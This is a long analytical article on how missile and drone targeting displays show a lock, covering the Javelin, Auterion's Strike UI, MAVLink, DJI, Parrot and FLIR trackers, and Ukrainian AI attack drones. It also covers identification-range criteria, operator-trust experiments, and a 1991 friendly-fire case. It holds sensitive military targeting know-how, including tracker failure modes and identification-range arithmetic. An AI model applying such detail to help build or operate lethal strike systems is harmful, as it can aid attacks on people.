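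Some missiles signal acquisition by sound. The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, has a heat-seeking sensor that produces no picture, as the U.S. Army notes in its Javelin circular. Its gunner hears a tone when the seeker picks up a heat source, and pilots hear a similar tone from the Sidewinder air-to-air missile. The tone lets operators watch the aircraft instead of a symbol, but it doesn't mark the target's position on a screen. If two aircraft are close together, the operator has to use the direction of the weapon or its seeker to infer which one is causing the tone. On a Javelin, solid gates show which part of the picture the seeker is following.

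The Javelin also makes sounds, but the ones described in the circular concern its equipment, not lock. The gunner hears a pop when the seeker's cooling unit starts, and may hear clicking if a spent battery stays in the launch unit.

### A sharper sight with the same seeker

The Army is introducing a smaller and lighter launch unit with modern daylight and infrared cameras. Army testers compared it with the Block 1 unit in Alaska in March 2023 and in the Arizona desert that August. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, observed both trials. In its fiscal year 2024 report, *Javelin Antitank Missile System*, the office found that soldiers engaged targets by day and night at least as well with the new unit as with the old one. Gunners preferred its clearer picture and smaller size. The office also considered it better for identifying targets beyond 2,500 metres, the maximum range that the Javelin's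 design has to meet.

DOT&E rated the upgraded system operationally effective but not operationally suitable, because a software fault caused three system aborts. The following year's report, *Javelin Antitank Missile System* (fiscal year 2025), left these ratings unchanged. Engineers had produced two software updates for the fault, but soldiers hadn't yet tried them in the tests DOT&E wanted before the first unit received the equipment. DOT&E expected urgent fielding to begin between January and March 2026.

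The trials offer only indirect evidence about wrong locks. "Engaging targets" covers everything from finding a vehicle to hitting it, and the public reports don't show how often soldiers locked onto the wrong vehicle or lost a lock. Some of the details are in a classified annex. A better camera should reduce identification mistakes, but it helps less when the gunner switches to the seeker's view. Both groups in the trials used missiles already in service, so soldiers with the new unit identified vehicles in a sharper picture and then had to find them again in the older seeker's picture.

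The next version of the missile, the G model, is due to have a new seeker. It failed a flight test in fiscal year 2022, and in its 2025 report DOT&E expected development and testing to continue for another four years. According to Think Defence, the new seeker will not need cooling. If so, its picture could appear sooner after activation, and the gunner would have less time to lose track of the vehicle before having to find it again in that picture.

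## What do drone ground stations show about a lock?

A Javelin gunner loses the seeker's picture at launch, but a drone operator can usually keep watching while the drone flies at its target, so a ground station can show whether the lock still holds. How much the operator learns depends on which states the tracker reports and which of those the ground station displays as symbols.

### Strike UI

*Strike UI*, documentation published by the drone software company Auterion, describes the controls for tracking and attacking a target with multicopters and fixed-wing drones. Its screenshots date from 2026. On the display, two buttons and a status field show the state of the track.

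| Element | Appearance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Track button | TRACK | Idle |
| Track button | TRACK, blinking green | Waiting for the operator to select a target |
| Track button | TRACKING, green | The operator has selected a target |
| Strike button | STRIKE | The tracker is following nothing |
| Strike button | STRIKE, blinking yellow | The tracker is following a target |
| Strike button | STRIKING, red | The drone is attacking |
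| Status field | INACTIVE | The tracker is following nothing |
| Status field | TRACKING, green | The tracker is following a target |

TRACKING on the button means that the operator has selected a target, while TRACKING in the status field means that the tracker is actively following one. If the tracker loses a van a second after the click, the operator has still selected a target but the tracker is no longer following it. The documentation doesn't specify whether the button changes in that case.

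The blinking yellow button means the drone's tracker has a lock. This is almost the opposite of blinking on a Javelin, where the gates flash when the seeker has no lock. On Strike UI, red means an attack is in progress, but on the Javelin's launch unit it means a fault. The button labels make a mix-up less likely, but someone trained on both displays could still misread a blink in their peripheral vision.

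A green crosshair on the video marks the area the tracker is following. An inset over the main picture shows the same area enlarged, and the operator can shift the tracked area with arrow controls. The inset makes the operator's choice easier to check and correct, but it appears only after the operator has picked a spot, so it doesn't make a small vehicle easier to click on. When the operator picks a spot by hand, the main picture also zooms in, which may push a neighbouring vehicle out of view when the operator needs to compare the two.

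After a track switch to the neighbouring van, that van would appear in the inset, enlarged, with the crosshair on it.

The strike button also aborts an attack. During an attack its label reads STRIKING, which doesn't indicate that pressing it again will stop the drone. After an abort, the drone keeps its heading for 2 kilometres and adjusts its altitude, then hovers if it is a multicopter or circles if it is a fixed-wing drone. At 30 metres per second, the 2 kilometres take 67 seconds. Auterion doesn't specify whether the tracker holds the target during that time or the operator has to designate it again. Its documentation also doesn't cover how late in an attack an abort still works.

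### Which object a click selects

If the drone runs an object detection app, Strike UI draws labelled boxes around the objects the app finds. A click inside a box starts the tracker on that object, using the box's size and centre. Where boxes overlap, the software selects the smallest box under the click.

Selecting the smallest box that contains the operator's click works well when one box lies inside another. If a person stands in front of a truck, the person's box may lie entirely within the truck's. The operator can select the person by clicking inside the smaller box, or the truck by clicking elsewhere in the larger one. If the rule favoured the larger box, the operator could not select the person.

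It works less well for two similar vehicles when one is partly behind the other. Suppose the near van's box measures 100 by 60 pixels, the far van's measures 80 by 48, and they overlap in a strip 30 pixels wide. The strip shows mostly the near van, but a click there selects the far van because its box is smaller. The strip can take up almost a quarter of the near van's box. How often this happens depends on the detection app, since some detectors draw a box only around the visible part of an object.

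If the operator clicks outside every box, the software places a default-size window around the spot and tracks whatever is inside it. This lets the operator track things the app doesn't recognise, such as a doorway or a vehicle under a net, but a click that narrowly misses its target also produces a lock. If delayed video puts a click just behind a truck's bumper, the tracker starts on a patch of road and perhaps part of the truck. The documentation lists the same green TRACKING and blinking yellow STRIKE for this window as for a labelled truck, so the operator would have to notice the mistake in the inset or from the position of the crosshair.

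A display that ignored clicks outside the boxes would prevent this error, but operators would then be unable to select any object the detector missed. Using a separate word for a track that began outside the boxes would be less restrictive, but Auterion's documentation doesn't list one.

The labels come from outside Strike UI. Auterion lets developers supply their own detection apps, so identical boxes labeled "truck" on two drones may come from different software. An operator who has learned to trust the labels on one drone has little reason to trust them equally on another.

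### Conditions without an indication

Auterion's documentation describes no separate indication for a weak match, coasting, losing the target or finding it again. By the published definitions, losing a target should return the status field to INACTIVE, the same value it shows before the operator has selected anything. An operator who looks away and then sees INACTIVE can't tell from the field whether the tracker lost the target or a colleague cancelled the track.

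Neither TRACKING nor INACTIVE describes coasting well. If the status stays at TRACKING while a van is behind a tree, the operator sees that word in green and a crosshair over leaves. If the status changes to INACTIVE, the operator may designate another target even though the tracker was about to pick up the van again.

The documentation is a user guide, not a full specification, so the software may display warnings that the guide omits. An attentive operator could also notice a problem in the inset before any wording on the display changed, for instance if the vehicle slid towards the inset's edge.

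### How other systems divide up the states

Other trackers report more. MAVLink is an open format for the messages that drones, cameras and ground stations exchange. DJI's camera drones use a function called ActiveTrack to follow a person or vehicle, and DJI's *class ActiveTrackTrackingState* lists its states for app developers. Parrot's *Onboard Tracker feature* does the same for the ANAFI Ai, a small camera drone. ManualsLib (2020) hosts the manual for the FLIR M500, the marine camera that replaces its box with a "Tracking" icon.

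In the table, "yes" means that the documentation gives a condition a state of its own.

| System | Searching | Awaiting confirmation | Tracking | Low confidence | Coasting | Lost | Automatically reacquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike UI | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| MAVLink | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| DJI ActiveTrack | No | Yes | Yes, with high confidence | Yes | No | No | No |
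| Parrot ANAFI Ai | Yes, after a loss | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, once the drone gives up | No |
| FLIR M500 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not separate from searching | No, returns to the starting state | No |

The entries for MAVLink, DJI and Parrot describe the data a program can get from the drone. The designer of each app decides how much of that data to display. The entries for Strike UI and the M500 describe what the user sees.

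MAVLink has a flag for coasting and another for an unspecified tracking error, but no flag for a lost target and no field for a confidence score. A related message carries accuracy estimates for the target's position and speed. These don't measure confidence that the camera is following the right target, so it could report a van's position to within a metre while following the wrong van.

ActiveTrack requires the user to confirm a target before the drone starts to follow it. Until then, the drone hovers and turns its camera with the target. If the drone can't accept a confirmation, it can report a reason, such as the target being unstable, too far away or behind an obstacle, although two DJI models don't support this. Strike UI also requires a press before it acts, but that single press both approves the target and orders the attack.

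ActiveTrack's low-confidence state means that the drone will soon prompt the user to confirm the target or may lose it altogether. Of the five systems, only ActiveTrack is documented as being able to prompt the user to confirm the target's identity because the tracker's confidence is low. DJI doesn't publish the confidence level at which the state changes, and the app receives one of two categories rather than a number. The app also receives the target's type, with separate labels for cars and vans.

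Parrot's tracker distinguishes a temporary loss of the target from a permanent one. In the "searching" state, the drone has lost the target and is trying to find it again. If the search takes too long, the drone abandons the target permanently. Parrot doesn't give the time limit.

The drone sends a message whenever the state changes, so an app that logs these messages can detect that a target went from tracking to searching and back. An app that displays only the latest state would show "tracking" again, with no sign of the interruption. The target's number wouldn't confirm that the drone had found the same van, because the number identifies the track and the tracker could attach it to the wrong vehicle.

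Parrot also addresses one cause of wrong selections by including the time the camera took the picture in each command to start tracking, so the drone can apply the user's box to the frame the user was looking at.

On the M500, orange crosshairs flash twice a second inside the gate while the camera tries to acquire a target. If a wave hides a small boat, the tracker predicts the boat's position from its earlier motion and tries to reacquire it. If the search times out, the camera returns to its starting state and the user has to select the boat again. When the tracking box is switched off, the picture has more marks during a search than during tracking, which makes a loss easy to notice.

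None of the five has a state for a track switch, which the tracker itself doesn't register.

### What the tracker does not send

A ground station receives video and status messages. If the tracker detects that it is coasting but sends only "tracking", the ground station can't show the difference, however well its symbols are designed. If a state is missing from the display, the tracker may never have computed it, or may have computed it but not sent it.

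Software between the tracker and the screen can also keep a tracking state from reaching the operator. *Control a Camera*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot ArduPilot, lists MAVLink's tracking status message among those ArduPilot doesn't yet support. A ground station that relies on ArduPilot for this message won't receive the coasting flag, even though MAVLink defines it. A camera with its own MAVLink connection could still send the message.

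A ground station can receive a tracking state and still fail to display it. MAVLink assigns each tracking flag a number, with 1 for active and 8 for coasting, so a camera that reports both sends their sum, 9. A ground station that checks only whether "active" is among the flags will draw its normal lock symbol, while one that checks whether the number is exactly 1 will show no lock. The flag definitions don't specify whether a camera should keep "active" set while it coasts.

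The ground station could try to detect tracking errors itself, for example by warning the operator when the crosshair jumps 50 pixels between two frames. But it would have to infer the tracker's state from indirect signs like this, which are unreliable. Harmless camera shake might cause a jump, and a switch between two vans driving side by side might cause hardly any.

A ground station may also show the gate in the wrong position. MAVLink lets a camera draw the gate into the video or send its coordinates separately for the ground station to draw. A gate drawn into the video always matches the picture beneath it, but separate coordinates may arrive before the picture they belong to, and MAVLink's image-tracking message has no time or frame number to match them.

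Suppose a fixed camera watches identical 7-metre trucks driving at 10 metres per second with 10-metre gaps. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds later than the coordinates, the ground station draws the gate 3 metres ahead of the tracked truck. If it arrives 1.7 seconds later, the gate sits on the truck in front, so the display marks the wrong vehicle even though the tracker is following the right one. A camera that turns with its target avoids most of this error because the target stays near the middle of every frame.

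### Lock displays on drones in Ukraine

The drones that Ukraine uses have no standard lock display. More than 200 companies are developing or building drones with AI, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою*, an August 2026 report that draws on the Ukrainian defence ministry. The state's online marketplace for military units offered 46 such products. Public descriptions, mostly by reporters and soldiers, cover only a few of them.

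*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025) gives the fullest account of what a pilot sees on screen. Its reporter watched a test of Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other companies' drones. The pilot wore goggles and flew an unarmed drone towards a black SUV. He moved a square white cursor over the vehicle, and a window in the upper left corner showed a stabilized close-up of it. When he selected "pixel lock", the word "ENGAGE" appeared in a red banner and thin black crosshairs settled on the middle of the SUV. The drone then dived by itself until the pilot took back control just before impact.

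Underdog's close-up appears before the lock, so the pilot can use it to check whether the cursor is on the right vehicle, while Strike UI's inset appears only after the designation. A single command from the Underdog pilot both locks the tracker and hands over the flying, and in the Underdog test the crosshairs settled as the attack began. Strike UI tracks the target before the drone starts its attack, which gives the operator time to see whether the crosshair stays on the vehicle.

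"ENGAGE" means that the attack has started. It doesn't indicate how good the match is or what the target is. At one point the drone turned towards the van the pilot was sitting in, and the display briefly showed the option to lock onto it.

The drone stayed on the SUV for half an hour, whatever the driver did. The New York Times noted that the conditions were easy, with daylight, slow speeds, a clear view and a single vehicle. The tracker had no second SUV to switch to, so the test couldn't show what the display looks like after a switch. NORDA had delivered more than 50,000 of the modules to front-line units by the end of 2025.

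Accounts of the Hornet, an American fixed-wing attack drone, focus on how the operator chooses a target. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that on-screen prompts name the type of each object the software has detected, and that the operator decides which to attack. A reporter who spent several days with a Hornet crew describes the process slightly differently in NV's *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (July 2026). In that account, the operator gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over the vehicle, and the drone then locks on and guides itself.

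Neither article describes what changes on the screen when the Hornet locks onto a target. The operator may see a solid box, a word, or no sign except the drone's own movement. The manufacturer publishes very little about the drone, and Shumlianskyi relied on Russian studies of wreckage and on press reports to avoid revealing anything new.

NV's article also states that the lock holds when a driver speeds up or swerves. The article draws on the experience of a successful crew and gives no count of failures. Shumlianskyi mentions misses in which the automatic lock didn't allow for small obstacles or the drone couldn't turn sharply enough. He also mentions cases in which a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry, which he takes as a sign that such troops may be on its list of priority targets. A new choice of target by the operator or a track switch would explain these cases equally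 well. People on the ground see only that the drone turned, but a recording of the operator's screen and commands could show whether the operator chose a new target or the track switched.

Some systems move the operator's mark by design. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says his guidance system has learned to recognise cars, motorcycles and other objects. If he sets a point from two or three kilometres away during the approach, he says, the system moves it to the car.

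This correction makes it much easier to hit a small object. But the tracker can also end up on something other than what the pilot marked, so the pilot needs to see where it went. If there were two cars on the road and the display left the mark where the pilot had put it, the pilot couldn't tell which car the software had chosen. Mex doesn't describe how his screen shows the adjustment.

Detection software may also mark a target before the operator can make it out. One person quoted by the Radio Svoboda journalist Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (October 2026), praises AI that detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a small square on it when the pilot may not see it. The square shows the pilot where to look, but the pilot can't confirm what is inside it until the drone gets closer.

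An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps told The War Zone, in *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that AI on the corps's drones can recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator. The corps leaves the decision to the operator as a matter of policy. A photograph of the display wouldn't show this, because the same boxes could appear whether or not the drone was waiting for the operator's decision.

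*Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, which promotes a product of the American sensor maker Teledyne FLIR, calls traditional pixel lock "binary" because a locked-on drone keeps going until it hits something or loses the track. The company's software is meant to monitor its confidence in the track, break off an attack when conditions are no longer met, and recognise a target that reappears after being hidden.

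FLIR describes competitors' products as well as its own and gives no test results, but its description of older systems fits the two-state display in Auterion's documentation. FLIR says the drone uses the confidence score to make decisions, but doesn't say whether the operator sees the score. If the operator doesn't see it, the drone could break off because of a poor match without the operator knowing why.

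### When the link fails

The video often fails shortly before impact, when the target would be largest on the screen. Jamming is one cause. A Hornet can also lose its satellite connection during a sharp manoeuvre or a steep dive, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, whose interview with Business Insider is retold in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). When that happens, the tracker completes the attack without further commands.

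The target may still look small in the last picture the operator receives. Shumlianskyi gives the Hornet's speed in a dive as up to 200 kilometres per hour, or about 56 metres per second. If the link fails four seconds before impact at that speed, the drone is still about 220 metres from the target. With a camera that has a 60-degree view and 1,280 pixels across, a 7-metre truck seen from the side would be about 35 pixels long in that picture. The tracker continues to receive images as the truck grows much larger in view, but the operator doesn't see them.

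None of these accounts describes the screen after the link has failed. It could go black, fill with interference or freeze on the last frame. A frozen frame would be the most misleading, because it would still show the crosshair on the right truck and the status as TRACKING. Strike UI's listed elements don't include a lost-link indicator, though other parts of the ground station may have one.

Under MAVLink, every component regularly sends a "heartbeat" message to show that it is present and responding, and the ground station can warn the operator when these messages stop. It can also show how old the last tracking report is, but without new reports it can't show whether the tracker still has a lock, because that information is on the drone.

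How long a ground station can show an outdated status depends on how the drone reports its state. If a camera repeats its tracking status several times a second, the ground station gets a new report soon after a short interruption. Parrot's drone reports the state when it connects and when the state changes. If a report of a change were lost and the link didn't resend it, the display would keep showing the old state until the next change.

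Operators sometimes get their last view from another aircraft. The New York Times describes a Bumblebee drone's strike on a warehouse in a Russian-occupied border village. The drone comes from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot and navigator compared the building on their screen with a digital map and agreed it was the right one. The pilot said "Locked in" and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its connection on the way down but kept flying.

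A second drone broadcast video of the Bumblebee hitting an outside wall and exploding. The video showed the crew where the Bumblebee had struck, but it had no crosshair or gate from the Bumblebee's tracker. If the Bumblebee had hit the building next door, the crew couldn't have told from the video whether the tracker had switched buildings or the Bumblebee had missed the one it was following.

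## Can operators tell what is inside the box?

Following a vehicle takes much less detail than identifying it, so a tracker can hold a firm lock on a patch of the image that the operator can't identify. Engineers have measured this difference since the 1950s because it determines a sight's useful range.

### How much detail each judgement needs

In 1958, the American night-vision researcher John Johnson had observers look through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light, at scale models of military vehicles and at charts of dark and light bars. He measured the detail in the picture by the finest bars they could make out. A line pair is one dark bar and one light bar, and Johnson counted how many of the finest pairs would fit across a vehicle's smaller dimension, usually its height. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists the line-pair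 counts at which half of the observers succeeded.

| Judgement | What the observer can tell | Line pairs for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of military interest is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 |
| Orientation | Which way it is facing | 1.4 ± 0.35 |
| Recognition | Its class, such as tank or jeep | 4.0 ± 0.8 |
| Identification | Its type within the class, such as one model of tank | 6.4 ± 1.5 |

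Johnson meant these values as a rough guide for his own branch, but they were the standard for half a century. Even identification only establishes a vehicle's model, so it can't show which of two identical vans the operator chose.

### What 64 by 64 pixels can show

The Javelin seeker's detector is a grid of 64 by 64 heat-sensitive pixels. At 2,000 metres the seeker's 1-degree view is about 35 metres wide, so each pixel covers about 55 centimetres. Seen from the side, a tank 7 metres long and 2.3 metres high is about 13 pixels long and 4 high.

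A line pair needs at least one pixel for its dark bar and one for its light bar, so about two line pairs fit into the tank's height. That is twice as many as Johnson's observers needed for detection, but half as many as they needed for recognition and a third as many as for identification.

The launch unit's heat sight shows more detail. The original version sweeps a column of 240 detectors across a narrow view 2 degrees high, so the same tank covers about 8 rows of pixels. The table lists the distance at which each view reaches even odds by Johnson's values.

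| Judgement | Seeker | Launch unit, narrow view |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4,200 m | 7,900 m |
| Orientation | 3,000 m | 5,600 m |
| Recognition | 1,050 m | 2,000 m |
| Identification | 660 m | 1,200 m |

These distances come from geometry alone, and blur, haze or low contrast would shorten them. They still show why the gunner is supposed to work out what a vehicle is before switching to the seeker. At the original missile's maximum range of 2,000 metres, a gunner using the launch unit has a roughly even chance of recognising a tank as a tank, and the seeker only has to keep tracking it.

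The features that gunners learn to look for disappear at different distances. According to the U.S. Army, a tracked vehicle seen from the side shows five to seven small hot spots at its road wheels, while a wheeled vehicle shows two to five larger ones. Separating seven hot spots from the gaps between them takes about 14 pixels, and at 2,000 metres the whole tank is only 13 pixels long in the seeker's view. The engine is easier to see because it is a single large hot area. Tanks have it at the rear and most armoured personnel carriers at the front, so a gunner who can see which way the vehicle is facing may still be able to tell them apart. From the front, wheeled and tracked vehicles look much alike even in the launch unit's heat sight.

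Johnson's use of the smaller dimension ignores this difference between front and side, since the tank is 2.3 metres high from either direction. A revision in 1990 used the square root of the visible area instead, with new values of 3 line pairs for recognition and 6 for identification. The chance of success for other amounts of detail follows from a formula:

P = (N/N₅₀)ᴱ / (1 + (N/N₅₀)ᴱ), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 (N/N₅₀)

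N is the number of line pairs on the target, and N₅₀ is the number needed for a 50% chance of success. From the side, the tank has an area of at most 16 square metres, which gives 3.7 line pairs in the seeker's view at 2,000 metres. From the front, it is 3.5 metres wide, which gives 2.6 line pairs. The formula gives a chance of recognition of about 67% from the side and 38% from the front, and a chance of identification of 18% from the side and 8% from the front.

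The recognition figures overstate how well operators can identify targets from the seeker's picture, because they include lucky guesses. Someone guessing between tank, truck and personnel carrier will be right a third of the time. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, estimate that a requirement of 3 line pairs for this choice rises to about 5.4 once lucky guesses are removed. By that standard, the seeker's picture at 2,000 metres is too coarse for recognition from either direction.

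### The metric that replaced Johnson's

Johnson's method rates a sight by the finest detail it can show, regardless of how clearly it shows coarser detail. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call it "fundamentally flawed" for this reason. The method is particularly unreliable for digital cameras, whose finest visible detail may reflect pixel spacing more than picture quality. It also does not measure the benefit of digital sharpening, which can make coarser details clearer without adding finer ones.

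The US Army's replacement, the Targeting Task Performance metric, adds up the visible detail at every level of fineness:

TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ

Here ξ is the fineness of the detail, in line pairs per milliradian (a milliradian is about 0.06 degrees). C is the contrast between the target and its background after the atmosphere has weakened it. CTF(ξ) is the faintest contrast a person can see at that fineness using the sight and its display. The integral covers only details where C exceeds CTF. Johnson's method weights all of these details equally, whereas the new metric gives a detail with four times the minimum contrast twice the weight of one that is barely visible. The square root keeps very strong contrast from dominating the result.

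Multiplying the metric by the square root of a target's area and dividing by the distance to it gives the detail on that target. The resulting numbers are larger than Johnson's. *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* (Hixson, Jacobs and Vollmerhausen, 2004) reports a ratio of about 2.7 to 1 for recognition and identification.

Because CTF includes the display and the eye, the metric also covers losses outside the camera. Sunlight on a drone operator's tablet hides faint differences in brightness, as does dimming a cockpit screen to preserve night vision. The tracker works from the image data, which these losses don't affect, so its lock can stay firm while the operator sees less of what is in the gate.

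### What else it could be

Identifying a vehicle depends only partly on the picture, because the operator must also tell the vehicle apart from the alternatives. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi army used Russian T-72 tanks, while Egypt, which fought on the American side, owned both Russian T-62s and American M60s. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs point out that a T-72 is harder to tell from an allied tank if the ally brings T-62s. The distance at which a sight can identify a T-72 is therefore meaningless without specifying which vehicles the tank might be confused with.

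Vollmerhausen and Jacobs measured this effect with pictures of 12 tracked military vehicles seen from several sides. Observers first had to show they could identify every vehicle in clear pictures. They then saw the vehicles as they would appear from farther away, with blur, noise or too few pixels. When the experimenters removed three vehicles that were easily confused with others in the set, the remaining nine were easier to identify.

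The table applies their results to a picture with 20 units of detail on the target, measured with the newer metric. The chances exclude lucky guesses and are calculated from their formula, which has the same form as the earlier one but a gentler slope.

| Task | Units needed for even odds | Chance of success with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell tanks, trucks and personnel carriers apart | 14.5 | 64% |
| Identify each of nine tracked vehicles | 20.0 | 50% |
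| Identify each of 12 tracked vehicles | 23.3 | 43% |

The gate and the lock indicator would look the same in all three cases. An operator who learned on one battlefield that a certain blur is always an enemy tank may be wrong on the next, where an ally drives a similar vehicle.

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs also found errors that a better picture doesn't remove. Some observers identified every vehicle in clear pictures, but groups of 20 averaged about 90%. The remaining errors had no connection with image quality, training or apparent motivation. They didn't know whether soldiers make these errors at the same rate in the field. If soldiers do, they would misidentify about one in ten vehicles, even when the vehicle fills the screen.

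Heat pictures usually make identification harder, because they don't show paint or markings. In a 2003 experiment with 12 tanks that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, observers needed 7.5 line pairs for an even chance of identifying a tank in visible light and 11.5 in infrared. Using the infrared figure lowers the chance of identifying the tank from the side in the Javelin seeker's view at 2,000 metres from 18% to about 3%. The researchers had removed giveaways such as fuel drums, which made the task harder than it might be in the field. For small boats, however, a 2008 study found that observers needed fewer line pairs in mid-wave infrared (2.8) than in grey-scale visible pictures (4.0).

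Heat can also help distinguish individual vehicles of the same model, which Johnson's levels don't cover. Two matching vans look alike in daylight, but if one has been driving for an hour and the other has just started, their engines and wheels will differ in brightness in a thermal image. The difference fades as the second van warms up. Around dawn and dusk, vehicles and their surroundings reach nearly the same temperature, and the image can lose much of its contrast.

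All of these experiments measure what people can tell from the picture alone. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs advise testers to keep observers away from the test site so that they have no other clues. A real operator may know that the only vehicles on a road belong to the enemy, or may have watched one leave a depot. This information can make up for a poor picture, but if it is wrong, the picture may not contain enough detail to correct it.

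### More pixels, wider views

Current drone cameras have far more pixels than the Javelin's seeker but often spread them over a much wider view. The seeker has 64 pixels per degree, while a drone camera with 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view has about 20. On this camera, the same tank is 4 line pairs high at about 320 metres and 6.4 at about 200 metres, less than a third of the seeker's distances. A lens with a 6-degree view would extend those distances to about 3,500 and 2,200 metres. An operator who wants to check a target's identity therefore gains more from a lens with a narrow view, or from flying closer, than from a camera advertised as high-definition.

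The operator may also see less detail than the camera recorded. To fit video into a radio link, software divides each frame into small blocks, often 8 by 8 pixels, and discards the faintest and finest detail in each. The tank at 320 metres is about 24 pixels long and 8 high, or three blocks, so the details that distinguish one model from another are among the first lost. Sjaardema and colleagues report that researchers have modelled compression as an extra blur. If this blur doubles the size of the smallest visible detail, it halves the distances at which an operator can make out a target, and the tank would have to be within 160 metres for even odds of recognition.

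A tracker on board the drone can work from the original video while the operator sees a compressed version. It can then follow a vehicle using details missing from the operator's picture, so its lock does not indicate how good that picture is. A tracker on the ground station has to use the compressed video too, so a bad link is more likely to disturb the lock and thereby warn the operator.

Raising the display's contrast is easy, but it may not help operators much with identification. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which contrast enhancement didn't significantly improve recognition. The study's researchers suspected that the pictures were too coarse to show the critical features at any contrast. Enhancement brings out rocks and bushes along with the vehicle.

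### When the software draws the box

So far the operator has had to judge the picture unaided. Software that marks or labels a target also influences where people look and what they expect to find.

Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull reported in 1999 that cues on a display helped people find expected targets hidden in terrain, but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. In 2001, Yeh and Wickens had 16 military personnel fly a simulated drone and search for camouflaged targets. The display cued some of the targets, and the cues were correct either always or 75% of the time. The cues again helped people find the expected targets, but people were more likely to miss uncued targets that were more important than the ones they were looking for.

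The cues in these experiments told people where to look, whereas a track gate appears after the operator has found something, so it doesn't help with searching. It probably still makes operators more likely to miss other things, because a bright box attracts the eye even after the search is over. An operator watching the gate on a truck could miss an ambulance pulling up beside it. Having to check whether the gate fits gives the operator even more reason to keep looking at it. Detection software that draws boxes before the operator has chosen anything, as on some Ukrainian drones, is close to what the experiments tested, so it should both help with searching and make operators more likely to miss other things.

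People's trust in such software depends on the mistakes they have seen. In experiments that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. Being told this raised their trust even when the trust was unwarranted.

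A plain track gate gives people little of this experience because it doesn't identify the object, so there is no identification that could prove wrong. An operator who has only seen gates stay on the designated vehicle may start to treat the gate as a sign that the vehicle is the right one.

A 2009 experiment by Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands comes closer to this problem. Combat identification aids send a radio query to a target, and a friendly target with a working transponder replies. If no reply comes, the aid shows "unknown", which can mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. In a simulated task, 24 people had to decide whether to shoot, and half of them knew how reliable the aid was. Those who knew adjusted their decisions to its reliability more appropriately than those who didn't. Soldiers can easily mistake "unknown", like a lock, for confirmation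 of an enemy, when it only means that the aid received no reply. Unlike a tracker, though, the aid collects some evidence about identity.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, tested a less reliable aid on 130 people with an average age of about 23. In each of 100 ten-second trials, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair and reported whether a person appeared in one of four drone photographs. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second. At the start of each trial, a detector announced "Danger" or "Clear", and participants could believe it or spend time checking the photographs.

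In every group, the detector caught 80% of the threats and raised a false alarm in 40% of the trials without one. The experimenters changed only how many of the trials contained a threat. As a result, the detector's overall reliability ranged from 62% to 70%, and the likelihood that its announcements were correct varied greatly. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from the experimenters' counts.

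| Overall reliability | Trials with a threat | "Danger" was right | "Clear" was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 10 of 100 | 18% | 96% |
| 66% | 30 of 100 | 46% | 88% |
| 70% | 50 of 100 | 67% | 75% |

The same arithmetic applies to a label on a box. If software mistakes a fixed share of civilian trucks for military ones, the label "military truck" will be right much more often near the front than on a road with mostly civilian traffic. The boxes and labels look identical in both places, so an operator's experience near the front will be misleading on the road.

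Chung and Yang sorted the participants by how their trust changed. Some updated their trust steadily as evidence came in, some had trust that swung widely, and some hardly trusted the detector. The last group was the least likely to follow it without checking. The result suggests that one operator will check a labelled box carefully and another will not check it at all, even after the same training.

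The experiment was easier than work in a real ground station in one way, because participants learned after every trial whether the detector had been right. A drone operator may never find out what was in a vehicle the drone destroyed. The experiment also made checking artificially hard, since people had to leave one task to do the other, while a track gate lies directly on the picture the operator needs to inspect. Soldiers may also behave differently from students. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which military observers were more likely to react to a possible target, while civilians tended to wait until they were certain.

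### A clear view of the wrong vehicles

Even a good picture and a perfect lock don't help if the operator is wrong about where the vehicle is. At about 1 a.m. on 17 February 1991, an American Apache helicopter in Iraq fired two laser-guided Hellfire missiles at two American armoured vehicles, a Bradley and an M113. The missiles killed two soldiers, wounded six and destroyed both vehicles. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reconstructs the case from interviews, logs and the helicopters' gun-camera recordings.

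American ground forces were spread along an east–west line about 6 kilometres north of the Saudi border. They had reported several enemy sightings north of that line, and their commanders sent three Apaches to look. The helicopters found two vehicles that seemed to match the reports. The battalion commander, who was leading the team and serving as gunner in one of the helicopters, read the wrong grid coordinate from his navigation system. This put the vehicles north of the American line, exactly where someone had reported the enemy. The commander on the ground relied on this position when he authorised the attack.

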